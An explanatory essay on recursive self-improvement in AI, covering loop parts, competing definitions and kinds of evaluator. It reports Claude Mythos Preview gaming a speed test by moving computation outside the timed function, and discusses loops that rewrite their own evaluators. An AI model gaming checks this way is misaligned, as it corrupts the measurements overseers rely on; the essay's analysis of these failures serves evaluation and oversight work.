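# Recursive self-improvement in AI: how it is defined, what signal drives it, and which parts of the loop people control

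## What a self-improvement loop consists of

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system improves its own ability, or its successor's, to make further improvements. In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Engineers now routinely build pieces of this process. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers, about three quarters of them from 2026, on systems that revise their own answers, train on data they have generated, rewrite the software around them or carry out AI research. Writers disagree about how much of this counts as RSI, but nearly all of the systems have the same few parts, and it is hard to judge a claim about RSI without knowing which part it concerns.

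Most such systems are built around a language model, a program that turns input text into output text using billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. *Training* sets the weights by running the model on examples or tasks and adjusting them to produce outputs that score better. An *agent* looks at some state of affairs, such as a file or an error message, acts on it by running code or calling a tool, looks at the result, and continues until it meets a stopping condition. A model that answers once and stops is not an agent. The *harness* is the software around the model that makes an agent possible, and it consists of prompts, tools, memory and control code. As Chen and colleagues point out, a harness can be inspected and edited, including by the agent itself, which makes harness edits the most concrete case of an AI system rewriting itself. Changing the weights, by contrast, requires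 further training.

A self-improvement loop makes a change, checks it, keeps or discards it, and repeats. The *target* is whatever the loop changes, which may be an answer, a model's weights, an agent's code or a research method. The *improver* proposes changes to the target and applies them. The *evaluator*, which may be a proof checker, a test suite, an AI judge or a person, scores each proposed change. The resulting score or verdict is the *improvement signal*. Chen and colleagues include the evaluator in their definition of self-improvement, since "better" has no meaning in the loop without one.

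The *acceptance rule* turns the signal into a decision about what to keep. The choice of rule can determine whether a result counts as an improvement. In April 2026 Anthropic described a session in which its model Claude Mythos Preview had finished speeding up a piece of code and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code. The median run took about 7.58 microseconds. One lucky run took 7.473, and the model recorded it as a new best. This would count as a 1.4 per cent improvement under a rule that keeps the best single timing, but not as an improvement under a rule that compares medians.

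Around all this lies the *sandbox*: the tasks, the evaluator, the acceptance rule, the budget of time and computing, and the permissions that limit what the improver may touch. (Programmers also use the word for a security container, which is a narrower thing.)

### The loop as an update rule

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, compress the loop into one line:

$$X^{(k+1)} = I^{(k)}(X^{(k)}; \Phi^{(k)})$$

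Here *k* counts versions. $X^{(k)}$ is the target at version *k*, and $X^{(k+1)}$ is the target after one more change. $\Phi^{(k)}$ (phi) is the feedback, which is any information that helps to judge results, find faults and steer the next change. It may come from people, task outcomes or AI judges. The current improver, $I^{(k)}$, uses this feedback to turn the current version of the target into the next one.

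The superscript on *I* shows that the improver can change between rounds, which makes recursion possible. If every round uses the same *I*, the process is ordinary optimisation, however much the target improves. Liu and colleagues let *X* stand for an output, a model, a harness, the environment in which an agent works, or the improver itself. When *X* is the improver, round *k* produces $I^{(k+1)}$, which round *k*+1 then uses.

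In their scheme the improver does everything: it proposes changes, evaluates them, selects among them and applies them. Evaluation and selection are worth keeping apart from the rest, because a system that can rewrite its way of proposing changes is in a very different position from one that can also rewrite its own marks. So *improver*, from here on, covers only the proposing and applying, and one round has three steps:

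- The improver takes $X^{(k)}$ and the feedback so far and proposes a candidate, *C*.
- The evaluator gives the candidate a score, $V(C)$.
- The acceptance rule decides. In the simplest case $X^{(k+1)} = C$ if $V(C) > V(X^{(k)})$, and otherwise the target stays as it was.

Many systems use a looser rule. Some keep an archive of earlier versions, including weaker ones, because a low-scoring version sometimes has good descendants.

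### A small loop, part by part

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes a miniature loop that the company has run on one model after another. Claude receives code that trains a small language model and instructions to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. People set the goal and the measure of success in advance. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. The score for each trial is the original code's running time divided by the fastest time Claude reached with every check passing.

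In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 16.5x that November. Anthropic reported 34x for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and by April Mythos Preview had reached about 52x. For comparison, an expert's reference solution reaches 4x, which Anthropic estimates would take a skilled person four to eight hours. No one claims that 4x is the human limit.

| Part of the loop | In the training-speed test |
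|---|---|
| Target | The code that trains the small model |
| Improver | Claude, with its harness |
| Evaluator | The correctness checks and a timer |
| Improvement signal | Pass or fail, and the running time |
| Acceptance rule | The fastest version that passes every check counts; people then discard invalid trials |
| Sandbox | The evaluator and acceptance rule, plus the starting code, the instructions, the processor and the limits on each run |

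(The small language model is not the target, although it is the thing in training. It only gives the code something to do.)

Anthropic warns against relying on the absolute multiple, because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and does not translate into a speedup of any real training run. The multiple is useful for comparing models, or a model and a person, on the same task. In July 2026 Anthropic added a harder variant that starts from already well-optimised code, and the scores show how much the starting code matters. Claude Mythos 5 scores 69.61x on the old variant and 8.36x on the new one. Claude Opus 5 scores about the same as Mythos 5 on the old variant, at 68.54x, but much higher on the new one, at 14.19x.

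Hardware differences affected even the like-for-like comparison. In the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 (a system card is the report that accompanies a model's release), Anthropic disclosed that it had never specified which processor the test ran on, so scores had varied with the hardware used for each run. When it fixed the processor and reran the recent models, Opus 4 scored 3.95x and Mythos Preview scored 60.81x. The gap between those two models is about fifteenfold on the corrected figures, down from about seventeenfold on the original ones, so the trend holds. The exact figures are less reliable, because the June card lists Mythos Preview's previously published score as 42.42x, while the April card lists it as 51.91x.

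The acceptance rule includes human review because a model can get around the timer, as Mythos Preview did in the April tests. The timer covered only one function call, and the model moved the real computation into a function that ran outside it, so the timed call only had to look up the answer. Anthropic excluded trials that failed its validation, and people checked all the top-scoring ones by hand. Without that step, the shorter measured time would have counted as faster training.

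The score depends on the improver's persistence as well as its skill. In the re-run, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 32.64x over about 30 trials, compared with 50.67x for its predecessor, Opus 4.7, though its best attempts came close to the older model's best. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one round of follow-up work and judged the result good enough.

Anthropic no longer runs the test at every release, although the June essay presents it that way. In September 2026 it did not run its automated research tasks on Claude Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already passed the highest human baselines on many of them and the results no longer had much influence on its decisions about risk. It instead reported a test built on real internal engineering problems.

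### Does the improver change, and does the sandbox change?

The climb from 3x to 52x is good evidence that each new Claude tends to be better at improving this particular target, but not that a self-improvement loop made it better. Within a single run, Claude can learn from its earlier attempts only by reading them, because the test doesn't change its weights or harness. Between releases, Anthropic trains a new model with a good deal of coding help from Claude, but the test has no step that uses the faster code to build the next Claude.

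Whether the improver changes is a separate question from whether the sandbox changes, but discussions of RSI often conflate them. Chen and colleagues, for instance, mainly distinguish systems that improve against a fixed outside evaluator from systems that alter both themselves and the criteria of improvement. This leaves little room for systems that alter only themselves or only the criteria. Liu and colleagues describe several such systems.

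STOP is a program for improving code that edits its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites itself and keeps an archive of its versions as possible starting points for later ones. Both systems change the improver but keep the human-written rules for scoring versions and deciding which to keep. POET instead changes the tasks. It trains controllers to cope with simulated environments and keeps mutating those environments, using the same procedure for mutation and training throughout. In RQGM, agents and the AI judges that score them evolve together.

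| | Sandbox stays the same | Sandbox changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Improver stays the same** | One run of the training-speed test | POET: new environments, same training procedure |
| **Improver changes** | STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine: self-editing code, same scoring rules | RQGM: agents and judges both evolve |

Some cases are harder to place than the table suggests. In AIDE², an outer AI program rewrites a second program that does machine-learning research. The second program is itself an improver, so its progress looks recursive, but Liu and colleagues note that the outer program stays fixed during the main run. AIDE² therefore belongs in the top left of the table. RQGM can replace its judges, but part of it stays fixed too. It checks each candidate judge against known correct answers, and the loop cannot alter this check. A check of this kind is called an *external anchor*.

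It also matters who makes the change. When Anthropic introduced the harder starting code, the sandbox changed but Mythos 5 did not, so the pair of tests would belong in the top right with POET. But people made that change deliberately and announced it. A loop that alters its own tasks or its own judge may do so without anyone noticing, and then a rising score could mean either a better system or an easier test.

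### What to ask of a claim

The questions below are in order, because later answers are of little use without the earlier ones. For example, asking whether a system has become better at improving is pointless if the signal used to measure this is broken.

1. Which definition is in use? Some people mean any system that helps to improve AI, others only one that builds its own successor unaided.
2. What signal says that a change is better, and where does it come from?
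3. How could that signal rise while the thing people wanted stays the same or gets worse? The trick with the timer is one way.
4. Did the loop work inside a fixed sandbox, or did the sandbox change along the way? If it changed, who or what changed it?
5. Has the power to improve grown? A better target does not settle this. It takes a comparison between the old improver and the new one, from the same starting point and on the same budget.
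6. What do people still decide? In the training-speed test they chose the task, wrote the checks, and threw out the runs that cheated.

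## Choosing a definition of recursive self-improvement

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that recursive self-improvement had not yet arrived. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, said that weak forms of it were arguably already running. The two statements are compatible because the two groups define the term differently. Definitions differ on what has to change, how much people may help, and whether progress has to speed up.

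### From Good's machine to seed AI

The idea of recursive self-improvement is older than the term. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

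This defines a level of ability rather than a process. The machine must be able to design a better machine, but it need not alter itself. Human help matters little, since the machine outdoes any helper. The explosion is a prediction about the machine and not part of the definition, so a reader can accept the definition and reject the prediction. J. S. Hall argues that if people can eventually build an AI equal to themselves, that AI could build another of the same level, but it doesn't follow that either the people or the AI could go on improving without limit. Good's machine starts above the human level, but a similar doubt applies, because after it designs one better machine, the next step might be much harder.

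In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002), then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, described self-improvement as a process in which an improver acts on a "content base", the stock of things it improves. In a *weakly* self-improving process, the content grows while the improver stays roughly constant. Human culture is an example because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, so it accumulates faster and faster, but human brains stay much the same. In a *strongly* self-improving process, improvements to the content also make the improver more intelligent. A *seed AI* is a system designed to understand and modify itself in this way. In the notation of the update rule, $X^{(k)}$ gets better in both processes, but this makes $I^{(k+1)}$ better than $I^{(k)}$ only in the strong one.

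Acceleration is neither sufficient nor necessary for RSI in Yudkowsky's sense. Culture accelerates without being strongly self-improving, and Yudkowsky warned against expecting exponential growth in the early stages, when the improver is still very weak and the programmers do nearly all the useful work. His definition therefore allows a lot of human help. The paper describes a stage at which the AI has taken over a significant share of the work but the programmers' creativity still drives almost all overall progress, and a later one at which both make the same kinds of improvement but the programmers are better at it. Progress continues without programmers only past a further point, which Yudkowsky called open-ended self-improvement, where each round of improvements reveals enough new ones to reach the next round.

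Yudkowsky compared this to dominoes: what matters is less how hard one falls than how many others it knocks over. The paper gives no formula, but a toy model makes the comparison easier to use. Suppose each improvement makes possible, on average, *r* further improvements of the same size. One initial improvement then leads to a total of

$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r} \quad \text{for } 0 \le r < 1.$$

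The total is 2 if *r* is 0.5 and 10 if *r* is 0.9, and it has no limit if *r* is 1 or more. Any *r* above zero counts as feedback, but the process sustains itself only when *r* is at least 1, and even then its speed depends on how long each round takes. In reality, *r* would fall as the easy improvements ran out, or rise as the improver got better at finding them. Someone who says RSI has begun may mean only that *r* is above zero, while a listener may take them to mean that it has reached 1.

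Yudkowsky later made a bolder prediction. According to the summary in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a rerun of the December 2008 post, a process that is good at improving other processes should either flatline or "FOOM" (explode) when turned on itself, and is very unlikely to progress at anything like a human pace. In the toy model, this means *r* is unlikely to stay close to 1 for long. This too is a prediction about strong self-improvement, though it is easy to mistake for part of the definition.

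A later survey of self-improving software, Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), makes a similar distinction. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) summarises its classification as three levels. Self-modification changes a program's code without necessarily improving it, as when a computer virus rewrites itself to avoid detection. *Weak RSI* improves performance within a fixed algorithmic framework, with diminishing returns. *Strong RSI* improves the ability to improve. Zhang and colleagues place nearly all current language models and agents at the weak level and find no deployed system that has convincingly reached the strong one.

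### How Anthropic and OpenAI use the term

Anthropic's June essay defines RSI as the point at which an AI system can design and develop its own successor "fully autonomously". Under this definition, the system must produce a new model without human help in its design or development, though people may still watch. In the essay's scenario of full RSI, most human effort moves to oversight and to checking the work of a "virtual lab" that AI systems run. The definition does not require progress to accelerate. Anthropic expects the pace under full RSI to depend on the supply of computing power and on how fast the AI systems find ways to use it more efficiently.

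Anthropic's definition of RSI excludes a scenario in which AI development is largely automated and the efficiency gains compound, but people still set research directions and judge results. Anthropic considers this scenario the most likely one on present evidence, and many other writers would call it RSI.

The definition sets a strict requirement for autonomy but doesn't require feedback. Read literally, it covers a system that builds a series of successors, each exactly as good as the last. Anthropic presumably doesn't mean this, since Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as writing of "more capable successors". But Yudkowsky's definition requires each successor to be better at building the next one, and a more capable successor isn't necessarily better at that.

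News coverage has mixed the strict sense with a looser one. In May 2026 Anthropic reported early signs of AI helping to speed up AI research and development, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) said this process is "known as recursive self-improvement". It also reports Clark's estimate of a better than 60 per cent chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. A reader could easily take the early signs as evidence that what Clark predicts is already under way.

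OpenAI has used the term for longer but has not defined it precisely. In June 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote about researchers using AI to do their research faster and called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He conceded that it was not the same as an AI system updating its own code autonomously (Fortune, 2025). In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) referred to "progress toward RSI", "rapid RSI" and "full RSI" without defining any of them. The adjectives suggest that RSI comes in degrees and need not be fast.

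OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, comes closest to defining RSI. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) introduces it as machine intelligence playing "a larger and larger role in its own development process". In this sense, RSI is a change in how AI is built, and people can remain part of that process. Pachocki writes that the central challenge is to automate AI research in a way that keeps them involved.

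OpenAI's milestones are more definite than its use of "RSI". It says it has built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal, set for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. An outsider with access could test whether the intern does what OpenAI claims, but would find it much harder to test "progress toward RSI", because OpenAI hasn't specified the end point.

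### A wide definition and a narrow one

Genewein and colleagues use a wide definition. For them RSI is the process in which AI assists its own research and development, which leads to better AI systems, which assist research still more, and so on. (Their title refers to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at the human level across the board, and artificial superintelligence, which would be more capable than large organisations of people.) They describe three routes, which they name after stages of human evolution:

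- The *genetic* route changes the design of the system: its code, training methods or chips. This is the narrow picture of RSI that most people have.
- The *memetic* route changes the data. Whatever an AI produces that saves effort later, such as a proof, a software tool or a note in memory, can contribute, and developers can train the next model on it. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by learning from games against itself while its design stayed fixed.
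- The *cooperative* route changes how a group of agents divides its work. Specialists use fewer resources, and the group spends what it saves on growing and specialising further. Merely running more copies in parallel doesn't qualify.

The definition doesn't require autonomy, though they think only fully autonomous improvement could lead to the most dramatic growth. They count neural architecture search, in which a program searches for better network designs, and automated tuning of training settings among the weak loops that are arguably already at work. The definition doesn't require lasting acceleration either. The process might speed up enormously, or it might stall because good feedback runs short or experiments become too expensive.

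Chen and colleagues define recursive self-improvement (RSI) much more narrowly. They distinguish *bounded self-refinement*, in which a system improves against a fixed outside evaluator, from *open-ended RSI*, in which it can also change the criteria or machinery of improvement. The distinction depends on what the loop can change, not on how fast it goes. They expect bounded self-refinement to converge, but open-ended RSI need not, because it has no fixed outside standard.

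Their position on human help is less clear. Their first definition of open-ended RSI doesn't mention people, but they later describe it as a closed loop that runs without human review and modifies its own evaluators. The later version is stricter, because a system that rewrote its own tests while a person approved every rewrite would satisfy only the first. Under either version, nearly all the papers in their survey are bounded, with an automatic signal and people auditing the results.

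### Editing one's own thinking and building a successor

The word "self" covers two different arrangements. Yudkowsky's seed AI modifies its own source code. A model that helps a laboratory train the next model works on a separate system, much as a human engineer does, and remains unchanged itself.

Only the first arrangement, in which a system edits its own thinking, requires the system to have a usable description of how that thinking works. Zhang and colleagues argue that this ability, which they call introspection, may be necessary for complete autonomous self-improvement. They prove that a program can, in principle, contain and run a simulation of its own source code, and they connect the result to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Reviewing the experiments, they find only "quasi-introspection" in today's language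 models. The models can monitor some of their own behaviour, but there is no evidence that they have full access to their own workings.

An AI that builds its successor doesn't need such access. Human engineers train good models without being able to read the weights, and an AI can follow the same routine of gathering data, running experiments and keeping what works. But the routine is slow. Genewein and colleagues point out that digital researchers, however fast they think, must still wait for increasingly large experiments to finish. An edit to a running program, by contrast, might take effect at once. The gap between generations also gives people a chance to test the new model before deploying it. A system that changes while it runs may not give them that chance.

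An agent that rewrites its own harness lies somewhere between a system that edits itself directly and an automated laboratory. It can read and change the prompts and code that steer it, but the model stays the same. So an argument that self-editing would lead to a sudden explosion doesn't automatically apply to automated laboratories or harness edits. Automated laboratories could still be fast or dangerous, but forecasts about them need their own evidence.

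### Five cases, six verdicts

It is easier to see how far the definitions diverge by applying all of them to the same five cases.

1. An engineer trains a new model using code that an AI wrote.
2. An AI finds an algorithm that makes AI training faster, as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has done.
3. An agent rewrites its harness, while the model inside it stays fixed.
4. A model answers questions, a filter discards the bad answers, and developers train the model on the rest.
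5. In a laboratory, AI does everything except choose the goals.

The verdicts below for Yudkowsky are based on his definition of strong self-improvement, and those for Chen and colleagues are based on their definition of open-ended RSI. OpenAI has not published a definition, so its row is inferred from how it uses the term.

| Definition | 1. AI-written code | 2. Faster training | 3. New harness | 4. Filtered answers | 5. All but the goals |
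|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | No | No | No | No | Only if AI could choose the goals better too |
| Yudkowsky | An early stage at most | If it yields a better improver | If the new harness makes better edits | If the model gets better at improving | If each generation is better at research |
| Anthropic | No | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI | Progress toward it | Progress toward it | Unclear | Unclear | Probably |
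| Genewein and colleagues | Yes, weakly | Yes, weakly | Yes, weakly | Yes, through data | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | No | No | Only if it also rewrites its tests | Only if it also rewrites the filter | Only if AI also rewrites the tests |

Everything in the table counts as RSI under Genewein and colleagues' definition, but nothing does under Anthropic's. A laboratory could therefore truthfully announce either that RSI has begun or that it has not, depending on which definition it used.

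The entries in Yudkowsky's row are conditional because the cases describe what changed, while his test depends on whether the next change came more easily. For example, if the laboratory uses the time saved by the faster training algorithm to train a model that is better at finding algorithms, the loop has fed back on the improver. If it uses the saving to cut its electricity bill instead, the same algorithm has led to nothing recursive. Applying the test would therefore require measuring how easily the next change came.

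Training on filtered answers is hard to classify for a similar reason. A better model may answer harder questions correctly, which provides better material for the next round of training. Genewein and colleagues count that as recursion through data. But the filter and the training method stay the same, and the model may stop improving once it has learned all it can from the answers that pass the filter. Chen and colleagues therefore class the process as bounded.

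The fifth case is the closest to what most people picture as recursive self-improvement, and its classification varies the most between definitions. Anthropic describes Claude's weaker judgement in choosing goals as the gap between today's AI and a system that could design its own successor, so a laboratory that still relies on people for that judgement does not qualify. Under Good's definition, the machine is not ultraintelligent if people choose the goals because they are better at it, but it might be if they are only exercising their authority. The scheme of Chen and colleagues takes the objective as given, so who chose it does not affect the classification.

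The word "goals" can also cover very different amounts of human control. People choose a goal when they tell a laboratory once a year to make the next model better at chemistry, and also when they pick which forty experiments to run this week. They have far more control over the work in the second case. Anyone who says that humans still set the direction should therefore say how often they do it and in how much detail.

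### Whose self?

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is. Today's agents are many instances of the same trained model. Something has to generate the signal that indicates whether they are improving, and something has to be able to change that signal. Salvaggio argues that where we draw the boundary around a system affects what we can understand about its abilities. On this account, a fully enclosed loop may amplify noise, like a microphone placed in front of its own loudspeaker.

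The objection is hardest to answer when applied to a company. According to OpenAI, people there still choose what to work on and which findings to pursue, and they make the final decision to expand, halt or release a system. They work alongside agents and use a large and growing amount of computing power. If "self" means the model, it is the wrong word, because the process produces a new model rather than improving the old one. This reading also gives the model credit for what many people did. "Self" could instead mean the whole organisation, including its staff and machines. The organisation does improve itself, but companies have always reinvested their gains in getting better at their work, so this reading makes RSI sound like ordinary business.

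Others complain that companies have stretched the term. In a blog post on the day OpenAI published its two pieces, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) suggested that RSI was the company's "new AGI" and noted that one of the pieces didn't spell out the abbreviation. His own definition, AI systems helping to train their successors, is also loose. DeepLearning.AI's *RSI Is the New AGI* collects reactions to Anthropic's account of its productivity. Ethan Mollick, of the Wharton business school, finds "some marketing" in the account alongside a lot of sincere belief, and the analyst Michael Spencer observes that the latest very large seed funding rounds went to start-ups focused on RSI. Companies have a commercial reason to prefer the more exciting term, though this doesn't show that their claims are false.

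Keeping people in the loop does not in itself loosen the definition of RSI, since Yudkowsky's 2002 scheme already had stages led by programmers. Anthropic's definition is stricter about people than that scheme was. But much current usage drops the requirement that the improver gets better at improving. Without that requirement, any use of AI in AI research can count as RSI or as progress toward it, and it is hard to see what evidence could show that a laboratory was not making progress. The complaint therefore applies more to OpenAI's undefined "progress toward RSI" than to Anthropic's essay, although Anthropic's definition leaves out the same requirement.

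Genewein and colleagues answer the worry about "self" by using the word in a purely structural sense, to mean that the process acts on itself. They would be equally happy with "recursive auto-improvement". On this view, improvements have to feed back into the process, but they don't have to be made to the same system. Turing Post, an AI newsletter, proposes much the same test, which is whether the gains make the next round of research more effective. If they do, progress can compound whether the gains end up in the old model, a new model or the staff's tools.

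The reply seems right about pace, since an intelligence explosion would be no smaller if the loop ran through several models and a company's employees. But a definition this broad also includes the decades-old feedback loop in which engineers use computers to design better computers. A claim that something new is happening therefore has to be about the strength of the feedback, which is *r* in the toy model, and not just the existence of a loop.

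The reply also doesn't help with questions of control. A regulator needs to know which system changed, who approved the change and who could have stopped it, and "the loop improved" contains none of that information. Salvaggio's point about boundaries therefore holds for these questions even if the word "self" is harmless.

### Which definition for which purpose

The wide definition of Genewein and colleagues is the best of the six for forecasting the pace of AI progress, provided that the forecaster estimates how strong the feedback is. Progress could speed up a great deal while people still choose the goals, and a forecaster who was waiting for full autonomy would miss the acceleration. Forecasting a date requires an event that either happens or doesn't. Anthropic's definition therefore suits Clark's prediction about the end of 2028, although whoever judges the prediction will want to agree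 in advance on how much human help "fully" rules out.

Experimenters need Yudkowsky's distinction because they want to know whether the new improver outperforms the old one under equal conditions. The distinction of Chen and colleagues is also useful, because a system that can rewrite its own tests can make them easier. The system doesn't need to be fully autonomous. A small agent that people supervise at every step can still show whether its tenth edit was better than its first because of the nine before it.

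Neither feedback nor full autonomy makes a good trigger for a rule. A rule based on feedback alone would cover automated tuning of training settings, which is routine, and enforcing it would depend on a quantity that laboratories are only beginning to measure. A company could avoid a rule based on full autonomy indefinitely by keeping one person to choose the goals, however little that person understood of the work. OpenAI has proposed requiring companies to publicly track their progress toward RSI, but without a definition each company could decide what to track.

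A rule works better with conditions that an inspector can check. The degrees of loop closure that Chen and colleagues set out are a reasonable start. They distinguish whether a person reviews each change, people only audit the results, or nobody reviews at all. A rule-maker could add whether the system can alter its own evaluator and whether it can start training a successor without a person's approval. None of these conditions requires deciding whether the system is "really" improving itself. Existing laws and company policies define such thresholds differently, and a system can fall under one but not another.

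## Defining what counts as an improvement

Every definition of RSI relies on some notion of a better system, but two reasonable measures of "better" can rate the same model differently. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lead the research group Epoch AI's index of results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way of scoring them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six met Epoch's standard for its employees.

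These models would have met a loop's goal if that goal were the top of the index, but not if it were the employee standard. In a loop, "better" means only "scores higher with this evaluator", so a claim of improvement is incomplete until someone names the evaluator.

### Writing an evaluator down

An evaluator needs tasks on which to try the candidate, a scoring function that marks each attempt, and usually some terms for cost. These fit into one formula for the score $V(C)$ that the acceptance rule uses:

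$$V(C) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(C, t_i) - \lambda\, c(C)$$

The tasks are $t_1$ to $t_n$, and $s(C, t_i)$ is candidate $C$'s mark on task $t_i$. Its average cost per task is $c(C)$, and $\lambda$ (lambda) is how much of the mark the designer would give up to save one unit of cost.

Suppose a coding agent solves 60 of 100 tasks at an average cost of $1 each, and with a rewritten harness it solves 64 at $3 each. If λ is 0.01 per dollar, the original scores 0.60 − 0.01 = 0.59 and the rewrite scores 0.64 − 0.03 = 0.61, so the loop keeps the rewrite. If λ is 0.03, the scores are 0.57 and 0.55, and the loop rejects it. Leaving cost out is the same as setting λ to zero, which can make a change look clever when its gain comes from spending more. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis of 34 ways to use extra computing on a model's answers, in which the largest gain, 7.1 points, took roughly 20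 times the computing.

Some constraints work better as fixed limits than as penalties in the score. When Anthropic had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix alignment failures in other models, each agent could train its target model for only about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents also could not use methods that copy behaviour from themselves or from any stronger model. Without that rule, an agent could have raised the score by transferring its existing abilities to the target, and the score would have been a poor measure of its skill at devising methods.

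The last item is a held-out test, whose tasks played no part in choosing or training the candidate. Among other things, it guards against mistaking luck for improvement. If the loop tries fifty rewrites of the coding agent that make no difference, each still has a 60 per cent chance of solving any given task. Chance alone typically moves a score on 100 tasks by about five points either way, and the highest of the fifty scores will average about 71. The loop would record an eleven-point improvement, which would vanish on 100 fresh tasks. The fresh tasks protect against this only as long as nobody uses them to choose between candidates. If the loop uses them after every round, it will start to select for luck on those tasks too.

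A written evaluator can be very short. Philipp Schmid's blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent edits training code, trains a model for a few minutes and keeps the edit only if *validation loss* drops. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text it did not train on. About 700 experiments produced some 20 changes that transferred, and these cut the time needed to match the quality of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Schmid also describes HarnessOpt-Bench, in which the agent gets feedback on one set of tasks while it edits its harness, and a separate system then scores the result on hidden tasks.

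### Four kinds of evaluator

Chen and colleagues rank the evaluators used in a loop by reliability. Proof checkers come first, followed by tests and other ways of running the candidate, then AI judges, and finally a model's own confidence. The more reliable evaluators generally handle a narrower range of tasks.

A proof checker needs a claim written in a formal language, such as the claim that a program's output is always in ascending order. The improver supplies a proof, and the checker checks whether every step follows logically from earlier ones. If it accepts the proof, the claim holds for every possible input, barring a fault in the checker. A loop can therefore run for many rounds with almost no risk of accepting a false improvement.

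A proof guarantees only the claim as written. If the claim is that a sorting program's output is always in order, a program that discards its input and returns an empty list satisfies it. The claim should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Checking a finished proof is usually much easier than finding it and stating formally what people want. For many goals, such as a helpful answer or a promising research plan, nobody knows how to write such a formal statement.

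**Tests and execution.** Most loops that improve code evaluate it by running it. A test gives the program an input and compares the output with the expected one, while a timer or benchmark returns a number. A failed test shows that the code is wrong, provided the test is correct, but a passed test shows only that the code worked on that input. Running the code can take anything from a fraction of a second of computing to a full training run, and writing good tests takes further work.

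Having a model write the tests saves that labour, but the tests may contain the same mistakes as the program and so fail to catch them. A model that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year may write a faulty calendar program and then a test that expects the same wrong date. Chen and colleagues describe a system called CoSPlay that tries to avoid this by revising a population of programs and a population of tests together, using each to find faults in the other.

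**AI judges.** Where nobody can write a test, a model can grade the answers. Developers may train a *reward model* by collecting people's choices between pairs of answers and teaching the model to predict them. Or they may give a general language model a marking guide and ask for a score. Chen and colleagues treat early work on these prompted judges as a landmark. It found that the judges agreed with people about 80 per cent of the time, but that their judgements depended partly on the order of the answers and were biased towards longer answers and their own.

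An agreement rate is an average over the answers in the study, so it doesn't guarantee that any single verdict is right. It may also overstate how well the judge will do inside a loop, because a loop searches for answers that the judge scores highly, including those it overrates. The judge's competence limits which faults it can reliably spot. Each verdict takes one run of the judge, and checking the judge takes human time. Some researchers split the overall mark into a list of yes-or-no questions, so that a person can at least see which of the judge's answers was wrong.

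**The model's own confidence.** A program can measure this by reading the probability the model assigned to its own text, asking the model to rate its confidence, or sampling many answers and checking how often they agree. These methods are the easiest to set up because they need no second system or answer key, but they don't guarantee correctness. If a model gives the same number in eighteen of twenty attempts at a question, the number may be right, or the model may have misinterpreted the question in the same way eighteen times. A loop that relies on confidence will therefore miss the mistakes the model makes with the most confidence.

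Chen and colleagues observe that researchers have demonstrated the strongest self-improvement where the evaluator was strongest. AlphaEvolve and its predecessor FunSearch, which found new mathematical constructions, are both in the top two levels. They describe this as a qualitative pattern in the literature, "not a measured law". Measuring the effect would require running one loop with four different evaluators on the same tasks, which they did not do. Proof checkers and tests are also most common in mathematics and programming, so part of the pattern may reflect how good language models are at those subjects.

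The ranking also does not hold in every case. Two carelessly written tests may well be less reliable than a competent judge who reads the whole program. The ranking is most useful as a warning that a reported gain based on an AI judge or the model's own confidence needs more outside checking than one based on a proof.

### Marking the answer or the working

Suppose a model simplifies the fraction 16/64 by crossing out both 6s. This gives 1/4, which is correct, so an evaluator that compares the final answer with an answer key awards full marks. But the same method also turns 12/24 into 1/4, when the right answer is 1/2.

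The error does lasting damage when a model trains on its own filtered answers. The STaR method, for instance, keeps any written reasoning that reached the right answer, so the cancelled sixes would go into the training set as an example to follow. A later method, ReST-MCTS*, addresses this by also scoring intermediate steps, using a search through many ways of continuing a solution. The problem also occurs outside arithmetic. Chen and colleagues report a study in which agents rediscovering the laws of a simulated physical world reached the correct answer while defending a mechanism that their own data contradicted.

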